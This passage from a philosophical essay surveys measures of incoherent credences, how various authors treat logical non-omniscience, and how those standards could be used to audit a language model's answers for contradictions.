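The result depends on how we limit the bets. De Bona and Finger compare the limit on total stakes with three others, one adapted from Julia Staffel's work and two due to Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. For credences of 0.7 and 0.5, they give:

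| Limit on the bets | Largest guaranteed loss |
|---|---|
| The stakes add up to 1 | 0.10 |
| Each stake is at most 1 | 0.20 |
| The most the agent could lose on each bet adds up to 1 | 0.17 |
| The most the bettor could lose on each bet adds up to 1 | 0.25 |

Capping each stake at 1 gives the smallest possible sum of the changes needed, instead of the largest single change. If a model gave fifty unrelated pairs of answers like this one in a long audit, its exploitability would still be 0.1, but the capped measure would rise to 10. Exploitability suits an auditor looking for the worst conflict, and the capped measure suits one who wants a total.

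Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also propose using degrees of incoherence for uncertainty about mathematics. They keep the ordinary standard, under which someone unsure of a theorem is incoherent, and measure how far that person falls short. This removes the need for impossible worlds in which the theorem is false.

### Whether less incoherence is better

A smaller number is only worth having if it brings some benefit. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. With the Brier penalty, an agent can move straight towards the nearest coherent credences, and even part of the journey helps:

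| Credences in A and not-A | Exploitability | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.025 | 1.713 | 0.013 |

The second pair is incoherent, but it dominates the first. The last pair is less incoherent than either, but far less accurate if A is true. So one agent can be less incoherent than another without being more accurate in every world.

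Still, for any incoherent credences c, the squared distance to the nearest coherent point g is the largest improvement that a rival can guarantee. Averaged with g's weights, any rival f beats c by |g − c|² − |g − f|², so no rival can guarantee more than |g − c|², and g itself guarantees that much. The largest guaranteed improvement is 0.02 for the first pair and only 0.00125 for the last. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, credits Staffel with showing that some move towards coherence both improves accuracy and reduces exposure to Dutch books, though he thinks her strategy needs a small change.

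In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects that the ranking of two agents by coherence can depend on luck. Two people spread their credence over the possible values of θ, the chance that a certain coin lands tails. Coherent credences would total 1. The first person's credences follow the curve 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite total, and the second's follow 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has a total of π, so the second person is less incoherent. They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each value of θ by the chance of the result given that value. If the coin lands heads, the first person's curve becomes flat with a total of 1, so that person is now coherent, while the second person's total is π/2. If it lands tails, the first person's total is still infinite and the second's is again π/2. Who ranks higher therefore depends on the toss, although neither person reasons better after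 one result than after the other.

The example relies on an unusual way of learning. Bayesians normally rescale credences to total 1 after multiplying, but Babic skips this step because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. Without it, even a coherent person who starts with a flat curve has a total of only 1/2 after one toss. Babic replies that rescaling loses nothing only for people who care whether credences are coherent and not how incoherent they are. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that the standard rule isn't defined for incoherent starting credences, and they use a betting argument to determine what a good updating plan should achieve. Babic's objection is a problem for anyone who compares two agents before and after they learn something, but it has less force against an audit that scores a single batch of answers. Babic himself finds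 the betting case for approximate coherence compelling.

### The penalty for an unproved theorem

Grading does not solve the problem of the student and Peirce's Law. The only coherent credence in the formula is 1, so her credence of 0.7 gives her an exploitability of 0.3, three times that of the model with 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A. In Savage's example, someone who gives each possible digit of π a credence of 0.1 has an exploitability of 0.9 if W respects arithmetic, because the credence in the right digit has to rise from 0.1 to 1. By this measure, sensible caution about a hard question is much worse than a plain conflict between two answers.

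For any claim that logic settles, exploitability is the gap between the agent's credence and the claim's truth value, so the auditor still needs to know the right answer. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in a formula that nobody has proved. The model's exploitability is 0.4 if the formula is a logical truth, and 0 if the formula is true in some worlds and false in others.

The score can also reward guessing. Carr describes a fictional Lagrange who goes directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but by ordinary standards it looks like a lucky guess. Carr therefore warns that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement by those standards. Similarly, a model that answered 1 for Peirce's Law without justification would cut its exploitability from 0.3 to 0.

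### Why concern for accuracy does not settle which worlds count

Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, argues that the accuracy argument cannot support the strict standard on its own, because its usual form already assumes that W contains only classically consistent worlds.

Someone who cares only about accuracy can justify leaving out worlds in which a contradiction is true by saying that no such world could be the real one. Dethier replies that this reasoning excludes far too many worlds. He counts "all whales are mammals" as a necessary truth, so it is false in no possible world, yet people had to examine whales to discover it. If W leaves out every world that could not be real, a rival with credence 1 in the claim dominates anyone who is less certain, including people who have never had any evidence about whales. Rationality would then require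 them to believe the claim even while they recognise that their evidence does not support it.

The claim that whales are mammals differs from a law of logic in how people can come to know it, which is a matter of evidence. Dethier, drawing on Smithies, suggests a repair based on this difference. We could adopt the principle that evidence rules out exactly those worlds that are classically inconsistent with it. Contradictory worlds are then ruled out even for someone with no evidence, while worlds with non-mammalian whales remain until the evidence excludes them. The accuracy theorem again supports the strict standard, but only because we have made the demand for logical omniscience a premise. Dethier doubts that any such premise is true, since he thinks it is sometimes rational to give a contradiction some credence.

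The best reply is to accept that accuracy alone cannot establish the premise and to defend it separately. The cases of the demon and the bear cub support it without using any accuracy score. Smithies also discusses David Chalmers's proposal to count every world that ideal reasoning without observation could not conclusively rule out. This draws the line in a suitable place, because it excludes worlds with the wrong digits of π and keeps those with non-mammalian whales. Once the worlds are chosen, the accuracy argument still shows how credences must fit together and how much accuracy an incoherent agent loses.

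A simpler defense of leaving out contradictory worlds is that an auditor can expose the clash in the hospital's eight rules by reasoning from the model's answers. Harm to users can't be the whole reason, because a false answer about a bus timetable also does harm, and nobody expects a coherence test to catch an error that can only be found by checking the timetable. This defense justifies the strict standard for relations that the auditor has worked out, but not for a formula that nobody has settled. The manager can act on the resulting warning without knowing why the model missed the clash. A developer trying to fix the model would want to know whether it overlooked something obvious or lacked the means to find the clash, but the strict score is the same in both cases.

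## The view that only possibilities the agent has not ruled out count

The strict standard scores a student who hasn't drawn the truth table for Peirce's Law the same as one who has drawn it and ignores the result. In 1967 Hacking proposed distinguishing them by changing which possibilities count. A person who hasn't found an answer has not yet ruled out the wrong ones, even if there is a known method for finding it, so a test of that person's opinions should count those wrong answers as possible.

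Hacking gives the examples of a man multiplying binary numerals and a newcomer finding a way round the London Underground. Both have to do some work before they have an answer. Nobody would call the newcomer irrational for not yet knowing where to change trains, and it is hard to see why we should judge the man more harshly just because he can do his work without going anywhere.

Hacking also points out that a bet pays only when someone finds out whether the claim is true. To collect from the student who sold a bet on Peirce's Law, the bettor has to complete the truth table. The bettor then profits from knowing something the student doesn't, much as if he had seen tomorrow's newspaper. But in the rain case, a bettor can win without knowing anything the agent doesn't.

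Hacking's weakened axioms keep the laws of probability but make each one depend on what the person has learned. Someone who has learned that a sentence is a logical truth must have credence 1 in it. Someone who has learned that D is the disjunction of A and B, and that K is their conjunction, must have credence c(A) + c(B) − c(K) in D. The student who is still drawing the truth table may have credence 0.7 in Peirce's Law, but must raise that credence to 1 on finishing the table.

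### Judging agents from where they stand

Pettigrew supports Hacking's proposal by considering what goes wrong when W is too small. If W contained only the actual world, people would be irrational whenever they didn't choose the option that was in fact best. Adding every world that could have been real still leaves W too small, because people have to discover some of the claims that are true in all of those worlds, as in Dethier's example of the whales.

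Pettigrew thinks both verdicts rest on the idea that a rational person does as well as possible with limited resources, judged from a limited point of view. On this view, logic gets no special treatment. A person who hasn't reasoned long enough may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true and there are only finitely many primes. But if one option is worse than another in every world the person has left open, choosing it is a mistake even from that person's own point of view.

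On this view, the worlds that count are the personally possible ones, which the agent has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other cognitive process. Seeing a goat rules out the worlds with no goat there. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out the worlds in which England won, but only for someone who has already learned that two teams can't both win and that South Africa and England are different teams.

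Pettigrew takes no side on what a logically impossible world is made of. He needs only four conditions:

- At each time, the agent has a set W of personally possible worlds.
- At each time, the agent has a set F of claims in which she has credences.
- Every claim in F is either true or false at every world in W.
- F need not contain a claim for every set of worlds, true in exactly those worlds and no others.

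Each claim gets its truth value separately, so a world can make both a claim and its denial true. The last condition matters for learning because an agent may rule out some worlds without having any claim that describes what she has learned.

The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average over her personally possible worlds. The betting and accuracy theorems still apply, because they hold whatever W contains, but the betting argument now supports a weaker conclusion. No bet will pay out in a logically impossible world, so the student who sold the bet on Peirce's Law for 0.7 is still certain to lose 0.3 once someone settles it. Satisfying the norm means only that the student couldn't have foreseen this loss. That is a reasonable way to judge a thinker, but it would do little to help the hospital manager whose ward has no doctor.

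### Ruled out, known and believed

Hacking explains these possibilities through what a person knows, while the philosopher Robert Williams uses what a person believes. A world is possible given what someone knows if it makes everything they know true, and possible given what they believe if it makes all their beliefs true. Pettigrew distinguishes personal possibility from both and defines it without relying on knowledge or belief, so the definition also works for an agent who has only credences.

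A test of full beliefs must distinguish believing something from ruling out the alternatives. In a lottery, someone can believe that ticket 1 will lose without ruling out that it will win. If W contained exactly the worlds in which everything the agent believes is true, including impossible ones, the agent would win every bet on its beliefs in every world. It would then pass at any threshold, even if it believed both that it would rain and that it would not.

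Using knowledge instead avoids this circularity, but nobody can know something false, so the actual world would always stay in W. But on Pettigrew's account, an agent can rule out the actual world by mistake. He mentions that we could limit this by counting a world as ruled out only if a reliable process excluded it, but he doesn't insist on it.

### Doubting logic with open eyes

A person can also be unsure of a logical truth without having missed any step. *Rational Illogicality* (Williams 2018) illustrates this with the liar sentence L, "L is not true". Either L or not L. If L, then L is not true, so we have both L and not L. If not L, then L is not true, which is what L states, so again we have both. Either way, we reach a contradiction in a few simple steps.

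Logicians disagree about which step to reject. Some give up the premise "L or not L", and others accept the contradiction. A person who has studied these options may reasonably be unsure which logic is correct, even though she knows what follows from what in each. More time or computing power wouldn't resolve her uncertainty.

Williams develops a norm called doxastic probabilism, which gives logic no special role and replaces the logically possible worlds with those the person's beliefs leave open. Suppose someone gives weight 0.8 to worlds that follow classical logic and 0.2 to worlds in which a sentence L, its denial and "L or not L" all fail to be true. Her credence in "L or not L" is then 0.8, and her credences are a weighted average over the worlds she takes seriously. Pettigrew is mainly concerned with someone who is certain that classical logic is correct but unsure what follows from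 it. Personally possible worlds can represent either kind of doubt, or both at once.

### What learning does to three claims

Pettigrew uses three claims, A, B and C, to show how the norm becomes stricter as an agent learns. C is the claim "A or B", but at first the agent has not noticed this, perhaps because she has not looked at C's logical form.

| World | A | B | C | Left after learning that C is "A or B" | Left after also learning that A and B exclude each other |
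|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | Yes | No |
| 2 | T | T | F | No | No |
| 3 | T | F | T | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | T | F | F | No | No |
| 5 | F | T | T | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | F | T | F | No | No |
| 7 | F | F | T | No | No |
| 8 | F | F | F | Yes | Yes |

When W contains all eight worlds, it rules out no credences, because the worlds are the corners of a cube and their weighted averages fill it. An agent may even have credence 0.6 in A and only 0.2 in C.

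Once she learns that C is "A or B", four worlds remain. Write λ₁, λ₃, λ₅ and λ₈ for their weights. Then c(A) = λ₁ + λ₃, c(B) = λ₁ + λ₅ and c(C) = λ₁ + λ₃ + λ₅, so

λ₅ = c(C) − c(A),
λ₃ = c(C) − c(B),
λ₁ = c(A) + c(B) − c(C),
λ₈ = 1 − c(C).

None of these weights can be negative, so her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C now fail. If she buys a bet on A for 0.6 and sells one on C for 0.2, she loses at least 0.4 in every remaining world, because C is true in every such world where A is.

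If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, she rules out the world with weight λ₁, and c(C) must equal c(A) + c(B). Credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in A, B and C passed before this discovery, but now if she buys bets on A and B and sells one on C at those prices, she loses 0.1 in every remaining world.

### Full beliefs without a shared logic

Pettigrew extends the norm to full beliefs with Rothschild's theorems. His version uses the two-way test, but the credences that fit the agent's beliefs and non-beliefs must satisfy Personal Probabilism instead of the ordinary laws of probability.

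Rothschild's proof still works when claims are sentences and some worlds are impossible. He treats claims as sets of worlds, so two claims that are true in the same worlds are the same claim, and his credences obey the ordinary laws of probability. Neither has to hold here, but the proof uses only the grid of worlds and claims, and Farkas's lemma applies to any such grid, whatever logic links the columns. If two sentences are equivalent but the agent doesn't know it, they get separate columns. There must be at least one world, and the grid stays finite because n sentences can produce at most 2ⁿ different rows.

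The two-way theorem needs one adjustment because Rothschild lets the agent's non-beliefs range over every set of worlds. Here they range only over the claims in F, so an agent can't fail for lacking a belief in a claim outside F.

Suppose the host with the two dinner guests is given "they will not both come" as a convoluted sentence and accepts it on a friend's word, without seeing how it bears on the claims that Ana will come and that Ben will come. All eight combinations of truth values are then open to her, including the one in which all three claims are true. If we put all the weight on that combination, each of her beliefs gets a credence of 1, so she passes at every threshold, even t = 1.

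When she sees that the three claims can't all be true, she rules out the world in which they are, and the highest threshold at which she can pass falls to 2/3. At a threshold of 0.7, she now fails with the same beliefs she held before. Holding all three claims was an excusable oversight, but now it is a fault until she gives one up.

The same change excuses the model that repeats a misprinted digit of π, provided it hasn't ruled out the world in which the misprint is correct. It also excuses the student who has no belief about Peirce's Law. In the two-way test she sells a bet on the law for t, but she keeps the money in the worlds where the law is false, and she hasn't ruled out all of those.

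But the personal standard is sometimes more demanding than the strict one, because experience rules out many worlds that logic allows. Suppose a model has learned that South Africa won in 2019, and later asserts that England did. The assertion is false in every world the model has left open, so it fails at any threshold above zero. On its own, it passes the strict standard, because an England win was logically possible. The personal standard is therefore better for an auditor who wants to catch a model contradicting its own information. But the auditor has to find out what the model has ruled out, which is difficult and which the strict standard doesn't require.

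### Learning without a sentence to learn

People often learn by becoming certain of a claim they already had an opinion about, as when a tutor confirms that Peirce's Law is a logical truth. Pettigrew argues that an agent must also be able to remove worlds directly. In the table, the agent who realises that C is "A or B" removes worlds 2, 4, 6 and 7, even though no claim on her list expresses what she realised.

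A case from the philosopher Daniel Garber shows that we can't describe all logical learning as directly removing worlds. Astronomers already knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit (E) when Einstein found that his gravitational field equations (H) implied it. The discovery seemed to support the equations. If H and E are the only claims, the discovery can remove only the world in which H is true and E is false. Someone already certain of E gives that world zero probability, so removing it doesn't change their confidence in H.

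The answer is to add the claim "H entails E" to the list. Suppose a scientist who is certain of E has these weights:

| H | H entails E | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.3 |
| True | False | 0.1 |
| False | True | 0.2 |
| False | False | 0.4 |

Her credence in H starts at 0.4. When she learns that H entails E, the remaining rows have a total weight of 0.5, and her credence in H rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

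But she can reason this way only if she understands the word "entails", which requires her to rule out the world in which H is true, "H entails E" is true, and E is false. None of her three claims is false only in that world, so accepting one of them would not rule out just that world. If we added a fourth claim that was false only there, she would first have to understand how it relates to the others, which raises the same problem. So she must be able to rule out some worlds without accepting a new sentence.

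Pettigrew's rule for updating, called superconditioning, covers both ways of learning. Find weights on the worlds that reproduce the agent's present credences, remove the weights of the worlds she rules out, and scale up the rest so that they total 1. If E is the set of worlds that remain, her new credence in X is

c′(X) = Σ_{w in E} λ_w·v_w(X) / Σ_{w in E} λ_w.

Suppose she knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 in A, B and C. The weights on worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 are then 2/12, 1/12, 6/12 and 3/12. If she discovers that A and B can't both be true, she removes world 1, and the other weights become 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. Her new credences in A, B and C are 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10, so her credence in C is the sum of the other two, as it should be.

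Pettigrew proves that if an agent plans to update in a way that breaks this rule, a bettor can guarantee a profit with one set of bets before the agent learns and another after. Some other combination of present and planned credences would also be more accurate than the agent's own in every world.

In that example only one set of weights fits her credences, so the rule determines what her new credences should be. With more worlds, it may not. Suppose she starts with all eight worlds and credence 1/2 in each of the three claims. If half the weight is on world 1 and half on world 8, learning that C is "A or B" changes none of her credences. If all eight worlds have equal weight, learning this raises her credence in C to 3/4. The rule permits both responses, so an auditor who knows only a model's credences can't always tell how it should respond to a proof.

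### When the agent rules out the truth

An agent can reason her way into ruling out the wrong worlds, including the actual one. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, find a gap in Pettigrew's argument here. After the agent learns something, Pettigrew checks her bets and her accuracy only in the worlds she still considers possible, so if she has ruled out the actual world, he does not check them there.

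In their example, an agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". If she becomes certain of E, she should raise her credence in X to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, but she plans to set it at 0.4 instead. A bettor sells her, for 0.40, a bet that returns 1 if X and E are both true, and for 0.08 a bet that returns 0.40 if E is false. If she becomes certain of E, the bettor also buys from her, for 0.40, a bet that returns 1 if X is true. Her results once she is certain of E are:

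| Is E true? | Is X true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −0.08 |
| Yes | No | −0.08 |
| No | Yes | −0.68 |
| No | No | +0.32 |

She loses 0.08 either way if she is right about E, but she may make a profit if she is wrong, so the loss is not guaranteed. The philosopher Michael Rescorla fixes this by cancelling the last bet and refunding its price if E is false. An agent who is certain of E doesn't mind this condition, because she thinks it will never apply. If she is certain that E is false, she will still accept the bet, because she expects a refund. She now loses 0.08 whatever she becomes certain of and whatever is true.

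Staffel and De Bona extend the repair to personally possible worlds, where the agent may lack a claim that expresses what she has learned. Their reflection principle requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might have later. They also require each set of planned credences to be compatible with her being certain of what she would have learned. Together these requirements imply superconditioning. In the example, her planned credence in "X and E" is 0.4 if she becomes certain of E and 0 if she becomes certain that E is false. Since her credence in E is 0.8, the average is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, but her present credence in "X and E" is 0.4.

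The stronger argument has an uncomfortable consequence when an agent miscalculates. Bob is thinking of hanging a swing from a tree for his children. He calculates whether the tree will hold, makes an avoidable mistake, and becomes certain that it will. Under the rule, he should update on this result and conclude that the swing is safe. Staffel and De Bona compare him with a man whose tree expert names the wrong species because of a mix-up. The two situations seem the same from each man's own perspective.

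One response is to accept the verdict and treat coherence as purely a matter of the agent's own perspective. Another is to keep the rule but add separate standards for how people become certain of things, so that we can fault Bob for his arithmetic and not for what he concluded from it. A third is to deny that credences are suitable for representing logical learning. Staffel and De Bona leave the choice open. For an audit, the second response seems best, because developers can use it to decide whether to look for a bad calculation or a failure to use its result. A coherence test would then need a companion test of the reasoning itself.

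Mistaken certainty can also make true beliefs fail the test. Suppose the host misremembers the train timetable and wrongly concludes that Ana and Ben can't both come, but still believes that each of them will. She fails at any threshold above 0.5, although both guests arrive. She has still made an error, because her opinions don't fit together.

### Plans for revising full beliefs

Pettigrew left open which ways of revising full beliefs avoid a guaranteed loss from bets placed before and after learning. Rooyakkers answers much of this question. His results concern plans for revision rather than actual changes of mind, because almost any actual change would fail a test based on bets placed at different times. At a threshold of 0.6, a person who believes a claim today and its denial tomorrow will pay 0.6 for a bet on each. Only one bet wins, returning 1, so the person loses 0.2 overall, even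 if excellent evidence arrived overnight.

A belief plan assigns a set of beliefs to each piece of evidence that the agent might receive. If she plans to believe X on learning E, she should now be willing to pay t for a bet on X that is refunded if E is false. Suppose the host believes that Ana will come, but plans to believe the opposite once she learns whether Ben is coming, whatever the answer. At a threshold of 0.6, she pays 0.6 for a bet that Ana will come and 0.6 for each of two conditional bets that Ana won't. Exactly one of the conditional bets is refunded, so she has spent 1.2 on the remaining two bets. Exactly one of those wins and pays 1, so she loses 0.2.

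Rooyakkers proves that an agent avoids every such loss in the two-way test if and only if her present beliefs match the high credences of some credence function, and the beliefs she plans to hold on learning E match that same function's high credences given E. Rooyakkers also shows that if the agent already has credences, the plans with the best expected accuracy are those that match her own credences in this way.

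Rooyakkers counts only logically possible worlds, but his proof also rests on a grid and Farkas's lemma, so it carries over to personally possible worlds. For a belief X that the agent plans to hold after ruling out every world outside E, the condition becomes

Σ_{w in E} λ_w·v_w(X) ≥ t·Σ_{w in E} λ_w.

If E has nonzero weight, dividing by that weight shows that the superconditioned credence in X must be at least t. For a claim she plans not to believe, the superconditioned credence must be at most t. So a plan for full beliefs is safe when it follows the high credences of some agent who superconditions.

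The host's case shows that this answer is weaker than it looks. At a threshold of 0.7, she believes her three claims and hasn't noticed that they can't all be true. Suppose she plans to keep all three even if she discovers that they clash. We can put all the weight on the world in which they are all true, which gives E no weight and so places no condition on her plan. No bets guarantee her a loss, because she loses nothing in the world where she never makes the discovery. But if she does make it and carries out her plan, she will immediately fail the ordinary test.

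Rooyakkers also considers a stricter test, which faults an agent if some set of bets can lose and can never win. Passing it at a threshold below 1 requires credences that give every world some weight. The host fails this test because the three conditional bets on her planned beliefs lose at least 0.1 in every world in E and are refunded in the other world. She must plan to give up at least one of the beliefs, but the theorem does not determine which. A simpler repair would be to require the beliefs planned for E to pass the ordinary test over the worlds in E, as Staffel and De Bona do for credences.

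Mistaken learning remains a problem for the accuracy version. Rooyakkers scores a plan in each world by the beliefs it prescribes for the evidence that is true in that world, so if an agent like Bob becomes certain of something false, the beliefs he actually adopts are not scored. Rooyakkers leaves a reflection principle for full beliefs to future work.

### Many easy steps and one hard result

Treating learning as the removal of worlds creates another difficulty, because removals combine automatically. In the table, an agent who knows that C is "A or B" has worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 left. Learning that A is false removes worlds 1 and 3, and learning that C is true removes world 8. Once she has learned both, only world 5 remains, where B is true. The norm then requires her to be certain of B, even if she has not put the two pieces of information together.

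That is a small demand with three claims. But suppose a model asserts that a hospital will follow each of eight staffing rules. Suppose also that understanding a rule removes every world in which the rule and the rota disagree. After the model has understood all eight, no world remains in which the hospital follows them all. Each step was easy, but by the personal standard the model is at fault for missing a clash that takes a long computer search to find.

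Pettigrew considers the general worry that omniscience might return in this form. He replies that a claim can't become true in all of an agent's worlds without the agent realising it, because the agent's own thinking must have ruled out every world in which the claim was false. This is convincing if thinking removes worlds one at a time, but less so if separate acts of understanding each remove thousands, since the agent may never have checked which worlds were left. A defender can insist that a world is removed only when the agent has combined the information that excludes it, so the impossible world in which the hospital follows all eight rules can remain. But then the removal of worlds no longer explains what we can expect the agent to notice, and we need an independent account of which pieces of information it has combined.

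## The view that an agent answers only for inferences within its reach

One way to decide which pieces of information an agent should have combined is to set a limit in advance and apply it to every agent. This approach keeps classical logic and doesn't require finding out which worlds the agent has ruled out. An agent is at fault for a clash between its beliefs if a short enough piece of reasoning would reveal it, or if a bettor of limited ability could profit from it, though it is difficult to say what counts as short. Kelly, who never connected her two facts about the grizzly cub, is at fault because she was one step away from seeing that she was in danger. The model that asserts eight incompatible staffing rules is excused because finding the clash takes a long computer search.

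### A smaller language

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to limit the agent's vocabulary. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Garber's agent has credences only in sentences relevant to the problem at hand and in combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not". For example, a seventeenth-century physicist's language would have no words from quantum mechanics. The language also includes sentences such as "H entails E", as in the case of Mercury's orbit, which Garber treats as unanalysed units.

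Within the small language, the agent must still be certain of every logical truth. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that some of these will always be too complicated for anyone to recognise. Twenty basic sentences give a truth table of 1,048,576 rows, and Garber's agent must be certain of any formula that is true in every row. Skipper and Bjerring add that the proposal misdescribes the problem. People miss entailments because their reasoning resources are limited, and a smaller vocabulary would not change that.

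### Why easy steps cannot define the worlds

A more promising idea is to let W include impossible worlds, but only those whose impossibility is hard to see. Skipper and Bjerring argue that this cannot work. Suppose an agent accepts the claim p₀ and ten conditionals, "if p₀ then p₁", "if p₁ then p₂" and so on up to "if p₉ then p₁₀". Then p₁₀ follows by ten applications of modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B".

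In a world where all eleven premises are true but p₁₀ is not, some true claim on the list from p₀ to p₁₀ comes immediately before one that isn't true, even though the conditional connecting them is true. Such a world breaks a single application of modus ponens, which is about as obvious as a logical fault can be. The same reasoning applies to any entailment with a step-by-step proof. So we must either exclude every world that breaks an easy step, which leaves only worlds that obey all of logic and brings back the demand for omniscience, or keep such worlds and excuse Kelly.

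### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring therefore place no restrictions on the impossible worlds and limit how far the agent can reason from them. We choose a set R of inference rules and a number n. A set of sentences n-entails A if at most n applications of the rules lead from the set to A. For example, if the only rule lets us infer either part of a conjunction, "A and B" 1-entails A, but "(A and B) and (A and B)" does not, because reaching A takes two applications. A may n-entail B, and B may n-entail C, without A n-entailing C, so a long proof can be beyond the agent's reach even when each step is easy.

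An impossible world in this model is a list of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and reasoning adds sentences to it. Skipper and Bjerring describe someone who knows that their boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work. Suppose this person gives weight 0.7 to a world that contains that conditional and "she did not cycle today", and 0.3 to a world that contains only the conditional. Neither world contains "she is not in a generous mood", so the person's credence in that sentence is 0. One step of reasoning can add it to the first world, raising the credence to 0.7.

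Two of their theorems describe what such an agent can achieve:

- If A n-entails B and the agent has credence x in A, some reasoning of at most n steps would give her a credence of at least x in B.
- If a proof of A takes at most n steps and needs no premises, some reasoning of at most n steps would make her certain of A.

The first rule holds because the agent can add B to every world that contains A without changing any world's weight. The student with credence 0.7 in Peirce's Law breaks neither rule, since both concern what she could come to believe.

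That is also the main weakness of the model. The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that it describes what an agent can infer, not what she should infer. She can always draw no inference, so she may keep whatever credences she has. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference within reach, because that would fill the mind with trivialities. They compare drawing every such inference to gathering every piece of evidence one could get.

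I find this convincing for a person in everyday life, but less so for an audit. If a language model has asserted A, "if A then B" and "not B", we can't excuse it on the grounds that B was too trivial to think about, because it has just answered a question about B. An auditor could therefore turn the formal model into a rule by faulting any set of assertions that n-entails a contradiction.

### Awareness and algorithms

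*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares several other ways computer scientists model an agent who doesn't know everything that follows from what she knows. In an awareness model, an agent knows a claim if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she considers possible. In a model of algorithmic knowledge, she has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for each claim, and she knows the claims for which it returns "yes". One example is an eavesdropper who can split up the messages she intercepts and decrypt those for which she has the key, but can't break a code. A search using those few rules determines which messages she can read.

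Awareness models represent credences poorly. Halpern and Pucella prove that all the ordinary laws of probability still hold in these models, so two equivalent formulas must have the same probability even if the agent doesn't know they are equivalent. Models with impossible worlds do better on this point because, without further restrictions, they require only that each probability lie between 0 and 1.

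Halpern and Pucella illustrate the difference with Alice, who doesn't know whether some large number is prime. If the number is prime, an awareness model has no world in which it isn't, although including one seems a natural way to represent her uncertainty. The model can only record that Alice is unaware of the answer. Algorithmic knowledge does somewhat better, but it requires us to specify which algorithm she uses.

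They suggest starting with every combination of answers and using a simple test to remove the clearly impossible ones. If the questions ask whether each of k numbers is prime, there are 2ᵏ combinations, or worlds. The test might establish that 3 is prime but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is, and giving it more resources would remove more worlds. This avoids the collapse because each world contains only answers to the k questions, not the steps of any proof. If an auditor chose the test and its computing budget, W would be the same for every agent.

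### A market in theorems

Another approach is to limit the bettor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) takes up a call by Hacking and Eells to weaken the betting test. Its theory of logical induction, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out in full, allows only bettors with limited computing time.

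Each day, a reasoner sets a price from 0 to 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a procedure that uses all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

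We judge a trader's success by valuing its holdings in every world where the rules for "and", "or" and "not" hold and all the sentences proved so far are true. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce a logical inductor for any theorem prover of this kind.

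In the long run, this forces every price to settle, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could gain at least 0.2 each time by buying low and selling high. The settled prices obey the laws of probability.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before anyone has proved them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and each day the question is what it outputs for a new input. If the prices of the three possible outputs kept adding up to more than 1.05, a trader could sell one share in each and gain at least 0.05 every time. So the total must approach 1, even if the program takes far too long to run. If remote digits of π are too hard for the traders to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, the credence Savage thought most people would have.

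However, an audit tests credences at a single time, and the theory places almost no constraints on those. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. If every price were set to 0 on day 23, for example, some traders would do very well that day, but their profit would be finite. So any finite set of credences, however contradictory, could be one day's prices from a logical inductor.

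The auditor also cannot work out how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so it would eventually violate one of these bounds. By searching for a proof and a violation at the same time, we could determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory that includes enough arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

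### Bettors who can combine only a few claims

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) adapts the idea to a single batch of answers from a language model. It proposes low exploitability as a definition of understanding, but the measure is useful to an auditor who doesn't accept that definition.

The auditor first chooses a set of inference rules. A bettor at level k may then bet on at most k claims at once, and only on claims that one of the rules connects. At level 2, these include a claim and its denial, or one claim in two wordings. Level 3 adds sets such as A, "if A then B" and B. Let Incₖ be the model's exploitability when only bettors at level k may bet. Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" has three parts:

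- Incₖ is the largest distance, over all the permitted sets of claims, between the model's credences on a set and the nearest coherent credences on it.
- Inc₂ ≤ Inc₃ ≤ …, and the sequence rises to the model's full exploitability.
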